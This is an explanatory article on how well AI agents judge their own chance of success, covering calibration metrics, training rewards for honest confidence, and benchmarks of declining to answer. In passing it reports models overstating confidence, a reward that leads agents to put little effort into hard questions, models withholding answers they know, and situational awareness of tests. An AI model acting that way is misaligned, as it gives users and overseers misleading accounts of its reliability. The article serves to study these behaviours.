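# Metacognitive calibration as a driver of AI agent performance

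## What it means for an agent to know its limits, and why that could pay

Metacognition is the ability to judge one's own knowledge and abilities and to use that judgement to guide one's actions. The term comes from psychology, but since about 2023 computer scientists have also applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running a program or searching the web, and reading the results. Ordinary software called the harness gives the model its tools, sets its budget and can intervene during a run. Metacognitive calibration is how closely an agent's judgement of its chances of success matches its actual results.

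Throughout a job, an agent makes choices that depend on how likely it is to get the job right as things stand. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug that makes an online shop charge some customers twice can accept or decline the job. If it accepts but is unsure how a payment library behaves, it can rely on what it learned in training or call a tool to look the behaviour up. If the bug report doesn't say whether refunds should go out automatically, the agent must ask or guess, because only a person can decide that. If it finds that it has no password for the payment system, it should stop, because further effort would be wasted. When it finishes a repair, it can submit it immediately or check it first. If the repair looks wrong, it can revise it or start again from scratch.

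### Monitoring and control

Psychologists divide metacognition into monitoring, which means estimating how well one is doing, and control, which means changing one's behaviour in response. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) takes this division from Nelson and Narens, who described a system in which a lower level does the work and an upper level monitors it and intervenes.

An agent can have either monitoring or control without the other. If the repair agent puts a 30% chance on its own patch and submits it anyway, it has monitoring without control. If it reruns every test after every edit, whether or not it is in doubt, it has a useful habit that doesn't depend on monitoring. The evidence for control in language models is weaker than the evidence for monitoring. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that monitoring signals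 often fail to regulate behaviour, and the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gave models exam questions of varying difficulty, always let them decline to answer, and raised the penalty for a wrong answer step by step. The models kept answering almost all the questions, even when the penalty was so high that the best policy was to decline most of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found the fault in the models' estimates, which were too high, rather than in their decisions, which were roughly rational given those estimates. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that an agent knows its limits, that it acts on what it knows, and that its results improve when it does.

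### Measuring self-knowledge

The simplest way to learn how likely an agent thinks it is to succeed is to ask it. The probability it states, in words or numbers, is its verbal confidence. Researchers can also derive a probability from the scores the model assigns to each possible next word. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that the two methods do not measure the same thing. Models mostly overstate their confidence when they put it into words.

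The table gives ten invented tasks. The last column is explained further on.

| Task | Stated confidence | Result | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | success | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | success | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | success | 80% |
| 4 | 90% | success | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | failure | 80% |
| 6 | 80% | success | 20% |
| 7 | 80% | failure | 20% |
| 8 | 80% | failure | 20% |
| 9 | 80% | failure | 20% |
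| 10 | 80% | failure | 20% |

An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance should succeed. This agent predicted 85% success on average and achieved 50%, so its overconfidence was 35 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap separately for each group of tasks given similar probabilities, then averages the sizes of the gaps. Tasks given a 90% chance succeeded 80% of the time, a gap of 10 points, and those given 80% succeeded 20% of the time, a gap of 60. The average is 35 points, or an ECE of 0.35. ECE equals overconfidence here only because the agent was overconfident in both groups. An agent that underrated easy tasks and overrated hard ones by the same amount would have no overconfidence on average but a large ECE.

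Discrimination, which psychologists call sensitivity, is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counting half. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. The success had higher confidence in 16 pairs, the two tied in 8, and the failure had higher confidence in one (task 6 against task 5). The AUROC is therefore (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

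In the last column, every 90% becomes 80% and every 80% becomes 20%. Each group's confidence now equals its success rate, so ECE falls to zero. AUROC stays at 0.80 because it depends only on the order of the confidences, which has not changed. Rescaling that keeps this order cannot separate task 6 from tasks 7 to 10. Setting every confidence to 50% would also bring ECE to zero, but it would cut AUROC to 0.5, leaving the agent perfectly calibrated yet unable to tell which tasks it will fail.

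The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better. The stated confidences score 0.345, the rescaled ones 0.16 and the flattened ones 0.25.

### The first measurements in language models

Work on self-knowledge in language models usually goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, studied models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse, and the largest model chose that option too rarely.

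They then had each model answer an open question, look at its answer again, and give the probability that it was true, called P(True). Without worked examples, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and close to 50%. With examples, they became reasonably calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. On short questions, showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped.

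The third measure, P(IK), for "I know", comes closest to what an agent needs because the model estimates it before answering. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, counted how many were right, and trained the model to predict that share. AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, which the training had not covered, but the arithmetic Brier score was a mediocre 0.19. When the researchers added arithmetic and other tasks to the training, arithmetic AUROC rose only to 0.99, while the Brier score fell to 0.04. The model could already distinguish the arithmetic problems it was likely to get right, but the probabilities it gave were inaccurate. On story completion, AUROC was 0.61 after trivia training alone and 0.85 after the broader training, so there the model had been poor at making that distinction in the first place.

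Kadavath and colleagues also tried rescaling on a real model. Their models looked badly miscalibrated after further training on human ratings, but flattening the probabilities with a single "temperature" of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. When a question has two possible answers, this temperature lowers 99% to about 86% and 90% to about 71%, without changing their order.

P(IK) may reflect how hard a question is for anyone more than what the model itself knows. To test this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different texts. Each predicted its own successes only slightly better than the other's. All of this work concerned single answers, but an agent has to predict the outcome of a long series of actions. On computer-terminal tasks, the three models in *Blind Spots* (2026) still overestimated their success rates by 13 to 41 percentage points.

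### When to act

What an agent should do with a probability depends on the stakes. Let success bring a gain R, failure a loss L, and declining nothing. If the chance of success is p, attempting the task is worth pR − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when

p > L / (R + L).

If success gains 1 point and failure loses 3, an agent should attempt a task only when its chance of success is above 75%. An agent that always reports 90% confidence will therefore attempt every task. If it actually succeeds 60% of the time, it will lose an average of 0.6 points per task even though it follows the rule.

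Many experiments apply this rule with different numbers. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a scheme that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, which puts the threshold at one half. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) sets the threshold directly. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer scores +0.15 and a wrong one −0.85. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tests models on four-option questions at both extremes. With +1 for right and −8 for wrong, a model should answer only if it is more than 89% confident. With +8 and −1, the threshold is 11%, and since even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, the model should never decline.

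If the agent gains 1 point for each of the ten tasks it completes and loses 3 for each it attempts and fails, acting on its stated confidences leads it to attempt all ten and score −10, with 5 points won and 15 lost. With the rescaled confidences, it attempts only the first five tasks and scores +1. An agent with perfect discrimination would attempt only the five tasks it can do and score +5. Calibration accounts for most of the improvement here because it stops the agent from taking bad bets, but gaining the last four points requires better discrimination.

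The rule also implies that self-knowledge sometimes has no value. When failure carries no penalty, the threshold is zero and the agent should always try. A test that counts successes and ignores failures therefore gives a calibrated agent no advantage over a reckless one. More generally, a wrong estimate does harm only if it and the true value fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

The same arithmetic applies to using tools, asking questions and checking work. If an agent would go ahead even without such a step, the step is worth the increase in its chance of success times (R + L). At the stakes above, looking up the payment library is worth 0.4 points if it raises the chance from 80% to 90%, so the agent should do it whenever the lookup itself loses fewer than 0.4 points. To apply the rule, the agent has to estimate its chance of success both with and without the help.

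### Why length could raise the stakes

Small error rates compound over a long task. If a job takes a hundred steps, each goes right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, the job succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If the agent checks each step and catches and repairs half of its errors, each step becomes 99.5% reliable and the job succeeds about 61% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally likely to fail, and that checks use no resources and never introduce errors. The last assumption matters a good deal, because a check that also turned one correct step in every 200 into an error would bring the figure back to 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives a similar relation between step accuracy and the length of task a model can complete, but finds that real models depart from it because their accuracy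 changes during a run and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

Self-knowledge is more valuable when some steps are riskier than others. Suppose that 90 of the hundred steps never fail and the other ten each fail one time in ten. Without checks, the job succeeds 35% of the time. If the agent can tell which ten steps can fail and checks only those, with the same rate of repair, success rises to 60%. An agent that doubts all its steps equally would need a hundred checks to get the same result.

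### Does competence need self-knowledge?

Knowing one's chance of success at a task is different from situational awareness, which is knowing what one is and what situation one is in. For an AI model, that includes knowing that it is an AI model and whether the present exchange is training, a test or real use. *AI Awareness* (2025) reviews benchmarks for situational awareness, on which models have steadily improved. The repair agent could know which model it is and who deployed it, and still have no idea whether its patch works. A weather-forecasting program can give excellent odds without having any information about itself. It is also unsettled whether situational awareness makes a model better at its work. *Taken out of context* (2023) considers whether it would help a model predict the next word, the basic training task, and leaves the question open.

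The view that capable planners need an accurate model of themselves draws on arguments about planning. Carlsmith's (2021) report on whether humans could lose control of advanced AI, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that many valuable tasks seem to call for plans based on a model of the world, especially in new situations that allow little trial and error. The report also describes "strategic awareness", which requires a model broad enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. A system with strategic awareness could answer, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power. To do so, it must include itself in its model. Carlsmith does not say so, but the model should arguably also include the planner's error rate, since a plan is bad if the planner will botch many of its steps.

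*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related mathematical result about agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of several sub-goals in sequence. If such an agent does nearly as well as the best possible one, its choices contain an accurate model of its environment, and the longer the goals it can handle, the more accurate the model must be. The proof gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways. Its choice shows which of the two it is more likely to achieve, and enough such choices determine the probability of every transition in the environment. Agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can repair a machine or fetch an engineer, and should fetch the engineer if the repair is likely to fail.

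That choice is effectively metacognitive, but the theorem only partly supports the self-knowledge view because it concerns the environment. It covers the robot's failures only insofar as they appear as uncertain results of its actions, and it doesn't cover slips in the robot's own reasoning. The original proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its surroundings, a condition that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes. Richens and colleagues note that they show a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it. Their result also doesn't imply that the agent could state its odds when asked.

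An old idea in robotics supports the other side. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine that keeps sensing its surroundings can do without an internal one. The repair agent can run the shop's tests and will learn more from the result than from any feeling of confidence. Carlsmith also gives this side some support, conceding that claims of the form "humans do this task with that capability, so AI will need it too" have a poor record. He imagines a company run by separate programs, where one proposes plans, another predicts earnings and a third judges legality. The programs plan together, though none of them does so alone. Van Duijn and colleagues make the parallel point that metacognition may belong to the whole system of model, harness and checks.

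Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, reply that this only moves the problem, because a filter or router placed around a model must itself be calibrated about when to step in. The objection is right about discrimination but too strong about calibration. In the ten-task example, a harness with the record of past results could refuse every task below 85% stated confidence and earn the same +1 as rescaling, with no change to the model. But it could not distinguish task 6 from task 7 using those confidences. For that it needs information of its own, such as a test suite. Software often comes with one, but the agent can't use tests to find out whether the shop's owner wants automatic refunds.

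High ability can also make up for poor self-knowledge. If a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 3, and declining scores 0, an agent that succeeds on 95% of its tasks and never declines earns 0.80 points per task. An agent that can do only 60% of them, but knows exactly which ones and declines the rest, earns 0.60. Simply comparing models' scores therefore cannot separate the effect of ability from that of self-knowledge. To measure what self-knowledge adds, an experiment has to hold ability fixed and change only what the agent knows about itself or what it does with that knowledge.

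## Training models to state honest confidence and to decline to answer

Most tests of language models score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero. A model that is 10% sure of someone's birthday therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is a large part of why models still hallucinate, which means confidently stating plausible falsehoods.

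### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces some false statements even if the text contains none. A model gives every possible statement a probability, so one can sort true statements from false ones by calling a statement true when its probability is high enough. This sorting makes errors where nothing in the training text separates true statements from false ones, and the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate of sorting errors. For example, no pattern predicts people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

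Developers try to remove such errors in the second stage, post-training. But they judge the results by benchmarks, where a model that guesses when unsure usually outscores an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for that answer. One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which agents try to repair real software and are scored on how many repairs pass a set of tests.

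OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model's accuracy is two percentage points higher, but if each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. The newer model would have scored slightly higher, at zero, by declining every question, since it was right on only 46% of those it attempted.

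Kalai and colleagues propose adding the penalty for mistakes to each question, along with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the paper mistakenly lists 2). These are the same stakes as in the earlier rule for when to act. At this threshold, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

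A model that often declines to answer does best when the penalty for wrong answers is high, while one that rarely declines does best when it is low, so no model can be best in both cases if the penalty is hidden. Stating the penalty lets one model adapt to each. It also lets researchers check the model's calibration by comparing its error rates at different thresholds, without asking it for a probability.

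Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more questions as the threshold rose, which is better than the models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* did, since those kept answering almost everything whatever the penalty. But the four still answered too many questions. At penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

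The same experiment tested a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, independently, and declined if it judged that the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard rank would leave it out. With the penalties stated, it improved the scores of all four models at every level. This supports the claim that scoring affects which methods look worth adopting. The experiment did not include training a model under the new scoring, so the claim that this scoring would make models more honest remains a prediction.

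### Rewarding an honest probability

Declining tells a user only that the model's confidence fell below some threshold. A stated probability is more useful, since each user can apply a threshold that suits the stakes. To train models to state one, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as the benchmarks do. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier score:

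reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the confidence the model states. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 − 0.95² = −0.90 at 95% confidence and 0 − 0.2² = −0.04 at 20%, whereas ordinary training would give zero for both. A right answer gets almost 1 at 95% confidence and 0.36 at 20%, so a model that always states low confidence loses reward on its right answers.

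If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For any question, the model earns the most by stating q = p, which makes the second term zero. The reward is then p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it says 60% and 0.27 if it says 90%. Damani and colleagues prove that other scoring rules also work if the penalty is bounded. The logarithmic score has an unbounded penalty and can reward deliberately wrong answers. Under that score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns zero.

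The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. To create uncertainty, the researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. They then tested the trained models on six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE | AUROC |
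|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The middle row is what one would expect from a model that assigns full confidence to every answer. Its calibration error equals its error rate, and its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong. RLCR removed nearly all of the miscalibration on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by about one point. Discrimination improved less, to an AUROC of 0.69, and calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still 0.21. On mathematics, a separately trained version reached 72.7% accuracy with an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for correctness-only training.

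The gain came mainly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty, ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A second model trained to judge the first one's answers did much better. On mathematics, it matched RLCR's calibration and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), but this approach required training and running two large models.

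None of this made the model noticeably better at HotpotQA or mathematics, but its stated confidence did help in choosing among several answers. The researchers had the RLCR model answer each question several times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence. On average over seven test sets, this was more accurate than a simple majority vote. Both methods used the same model, so the improvement came from using its self-assessment.

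### Search tools and code tools

An agent's confidence depends on both what the model learned in training and what its tools return. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a web-search tool with a code interpreter, which runs programs that the agent writes. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without a tool, with a tool that its instructions told it to use, and with a tool that it had learned to use through reinforcement learning. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three conditions.

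| Test | Tool | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Using search made the agent more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the tools' feedback explains the difference. A faulty program often stops with an error message, which is clear evidence of a mistake. A search nearly always returns some text, which often shares words with the question even when it doesn't answer it.

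The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The search questions were about facts and the code questions were about mathematics, so the subject changed along with the tool. Confidence in the wrong mathematical answers started at about 97%, which left little room for it to rise. An agent that is 87% confident in its wrong answers is still badly overconfident.

The team then trained search agents with several rewards, including the RLCR formula. Each cell below lists accuracy first and ECE second. SimpleQA-verified is a checked subset of SimpleQA, which the agents had not seen in training.

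| Model and test | Correctness only | RLCR reward | Margin-separated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Natural Questions | 43.1%, 0.53 | 22.3%, 0.09 | 45.5%, 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 61.1%, 0.36 | 65.2%, 0.22 | 69.3%, 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA-verified | 40.7%, 0.44 | 24.4%, 0.05 | 40.9%, 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B, Natural Questions | 45.7%, 0.45 | 28.5%, 0.12 | 45.5%, 0.27 |

The RLCR reward gave the best calibration but reduced accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and test, sometimes by almost half. The reward formula may be the cause, because it gives the agent little incentive to work at hard questions. A question that the agent has a 10% chance of getting right is worth 0.1 on average under ordinary scoring, but only 0.1² = 0.01 under RLCR, even if the agent states its confidence honestly. A bad answer given with zero confidence is worth 0, which is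 only slightly less. Low effort would also explain why AUROC rose as high as 0.94 on Natural Questions, since an agent that makes little effort can easily predict that it will fail.

The margin-separated reward makes giving up less attractive. A right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) and a wrong one earns −β₂q², so every right answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. When the weights β₁ and β₂ are equal, this is the RLCR formula with extra weight on correctness. With both set to 1, answering the 10% question earns 0.11 on average.

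This reward improved calibration in all nine combinations. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 8.2 points in the six with the two Qwen2.5 models and fell by less than a point in the three with Qwen3-4B. The agents never used their confidence to decide anything, so the gains are an effect of the training reward and don't show that self-knowledge helped. When a live web search replaced the fixed copy of Wikipedia, accuracy stayed within a point of the correctness-only agents' accuracy. For agents that used code, the same reward lowered ECE from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on the harder AIME 2024 problems.

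### Predicting the end of a long task

The rewards so far compare confidence with the correctness of an answer the model has just given. In a long task, it is more useful to estimate the probability that the attempt will eventually succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state that probability at every step. The main tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In each round of training, the agent attempted each task six times. The outcome of each attempt became the label for all its steps, and a Brier reward compared the stated confidence with that label. The agent was also rewarded for completing the task.

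On ALFWorld, training improved calibration and discrimination but not task success. The untrained agent completed 20% of its tasks, and the agents trained with four versions of the reward completed between 19% and 20%. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but lower confidence alone could explain much of this drop. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and training lowered average confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have an ECE near zero, even though it couldn't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

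Better evidence comes from the first three steps of each attempt, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% led to success before training and between 56% and 66% did afterwards. Hathidara reports early steps separately because failed attempts tend to run longer, which makes later steps easier to judge by their position alone. Over a whole run, the step number predicted the outcome at least as well as the trained agent's confidence did.

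Hathidara also separated two abilities that a single AUROC combines. The first is telling which tasks the agent will complete, and the second is telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Before training, AUROC in the early steps was 0.83 for the first and 0.61 for the second. After training, the first was between 0.85 and 0.90, though the increase was statistically clear for only one version of the reward, and the second showed no reliable change. The agent improved most at recognising early that it would fail a task. At the first step, before any feedback, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

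That kind of knowledge could help an agent decide at the start whether to hand a task to a person, but it is less useful for deciding whether to abandon an attempt and start over. Even at the start, its practical value was limited. If the agent attempted only the half of the tasks in which it was most confident, it succeeded on about 36% of them before training, and training did not raise that rate.

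The results were different in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. The success rate rose from 15% to 26%, and the agent became better at telling good attempts from bad ones within the first few steps. Since the training also rewarded success directly, the rise may have nothing to do with better calibration. Finding out would require training another agent on TextWorld for success alone.

### What models learn when they learn confidence

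A model trained to state accurate probabilities might learn to detect its own errors, or it might learn to rely on some other signal that usually accompanies correct answers. To distinguish these possibilities, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them.

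On topics left out of the training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the models stated the first predictions in words, while the researchers read the second from the network with a small trained component.

Yax and colleagues compared them with accuracy and consistency. Accuracy on a question was the probability that the model gave to the right option. Consistency measured how far the model concentrated its probability on any single option, right or wrong. It is 1 − H / log M, where H is the entropy (the spread) of the model's answers and M is the number of options, so it is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts it all on one option.

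Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

On medical topics it had not trained on, such as ophthalmology, Qwen3.5-9B's predicted accuracy correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its true accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, although its true accuracy on many questions was close to zero because it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, predicted accuracy correlated more strongly with true accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

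To check whether closeness to the training data was the cause, the team tested every trained model on every set of questions. When models were trained on arithmetic, their predictions followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. The further a question was from the training data, the more the predictions followed consistency. The predictions also came to follow consistency early in training, and accuracy only later and only on questions close to the training data.

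Consistency is a reasonable guide to correctness because the answers a competent model gives consistently are mostly right. It fails when the model has learned something false as firmly as it has learned facts. If the training text repeats a common mistake about a drug, the model will give the same wrong dose every time, and its internal state may look the same as when it has learned the right dose. Practice on similar questions can help, because the model can learn that it tends to get them wrong. Yax and colleagues compare this knowledge to what an outside observer could learn from the model's results, and it doesn't carry over to new subjects.

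Having the model decline when two of its answers disagree has the same weakness, because an error it makes every time will go undetected. This weakness may also partly explain why RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 on familiar questions to 0.21 on unfamiliar ones. An agent repairing the online shop could be sure of a command that the payment library dropped years ago. Asking it again would produce the same command with the same confidence, but running the code would expose the mistake.

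The models in this experiment were small and answered without reasoning first. A larger model that reasons before answering might detect that a high-confidence answer conflicts with other information it has learned. The experiment does not rule this out.

### How often frontier models decline when they should

The company Artificial Analysis regularly tests how the leading models handle questions they can't answer. Its *AA-Omniscience* (2025) asks for facts in more than forty subjects. When it appeared in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. A year later, the best results are far higher, even though the company has removed the questions that had become too easy.

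Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives nothing for declining, on a scale from −100 to 100. In results up to early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right. The same answers would score about 43 if each wrong one lost 3 points and about −29 if each lost 9, although a model told of those penalties might decline more often.

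Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon are much more cautious. Of the questions they did not get right, they answered only 4% wrongly. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has the next lowest rate at 8%, so a model can decline reliably without being large or having wide knowledge. Wide knowledge does not guarantee reliable declining either. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had wider knowledge than its peers but gave wrong answers more often and declined to answer less often.

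A low rate of wrong answers does not prove good self-knowledge, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Hu and colleagues warn that training a model to say "I don't know" can lead it to withhold things it does know. The test counts wrong answers that should have been refusals, but it doesn't measure how often a model declines questions it could have answered correctly. To measure that, the testers would have to make each model answer the questions it had declined and count how many it got right.

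## Coding agents offered paid contracts they may decline

An agent that declines a job it could have done gives up the pay. Barkan and colleagues offered language models paid programming contracts one at a time, and the models could decline any of them. The researchers already knew which tasks the models could do, so they could count needless refusals as well as failures.

A simpler experiment used the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, each of which asks for a single Python function. Before attempting a task, each model stated its chance of solving it in one try, after a warning that a later failure would have serious consequences. All the models, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, overestimated their chances. Most still did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although more capable Claude models were better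 than less capable ones.

The researchers switched off reasoning for these tasks because a model could otherwise have solved the problem in its reasoning before giving its estimate. The estimates are therefore real predictions, but the same models might predict better if they could reason first.

### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from the 271 tasks that every model had solved and the 193 that every model had failed. They listed every possible sequence of nine tasks, each either solvable or unsolvable, which gives 2⁹ = 512 sequences, and filled each position with a random task of that kind. Each contract therefore had a 50% chance of being solvable, regardless of the ones before it.

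The model earned $1 for an accepted contract if its code passed all the tests and lost $1 if the code failed any. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined in the same reply. If it accepted, it wrote the code and then received the result and its total profit so far. Its context included all earlier contracts, with its decisions, code and results. The model got no feedback on contracts it declined.

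The instructions warned that some contracts were very hard, advised the model to decline any it wasn't confident about, and described a past failure as a sign of overconfidence. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can apply advice to be cautious, not whether it would work out on its own that it should be.

The researchers left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed, where a model would have gained most from knowing its own strengths. A model could therefore recognise the solvable contracts by judging how hard a task is for language models in general, without knowing anything particular about itself.

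### Why accepting every contract earns nothing

Let a be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts, and b the share of unsolvable ones. Half of all contracts are solvable, and each of these earns $1 if the model accepts it. The other half are unsolvable, and each of these loses $1 if the model accepts it. The average profit per contract offered is therefore

½a − ½b = (a − b) / 2.

A model that accepts every contract has a = b = 1 and earns zero, whatever its AUROC, because it never uses its confidence to choose. Declining every contract or accepting half at random also earns zero, so declining more often does not by itself raise earnings. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could do would earn 50 cents a contract. One that accepts 65% of the solvable contracts and 35% of the unsolvable ones earns (0.65 − 0.35) / 2 = 0.15, or 15 cents a contract.

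The table shows a hypothetical model at different confidence thresholds for accepting a contract. Its discrimination stays constant, with an AUROC of 0.71. Its confidence is assumed to follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for solvable tasks and one for unsolvable tasks.

| Confidence demanded | Solvable contracts accepted | Unsolvable contracts accepted | All contracts accepted | Profit per contract |
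|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 cents |
| Low | 95% | 81% | 88% | 7 cents |
| Medium | 65% | 35% | 50% | 15 cents |
| High | 19% | 5% | 12% | 7 cents |
| Impossibly high | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 cents |

The model doubles its profit by accepting 50% of contracts instead of 88%. It ranks the tasks in the same order throughout, so it has not become any better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. It would have to improve at this to earn more than 15 cents.

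OpenAI's GPT-4.1 shows the same effect with real estimates. In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a post that preceded the paper, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) applied their own thresholds to the confidences that models had stated on BigCodeBench, weighting the tasks so that half were solvable. Taken at face value, GPT-4.1's estimates implied that it should accept every contract, for a profit of zero. With the best threshold, the same estimates would have earned about 10 cents a contract. The researchers chose that threshold using the same results, so a user setting one in advance would probably earn somewhat less.

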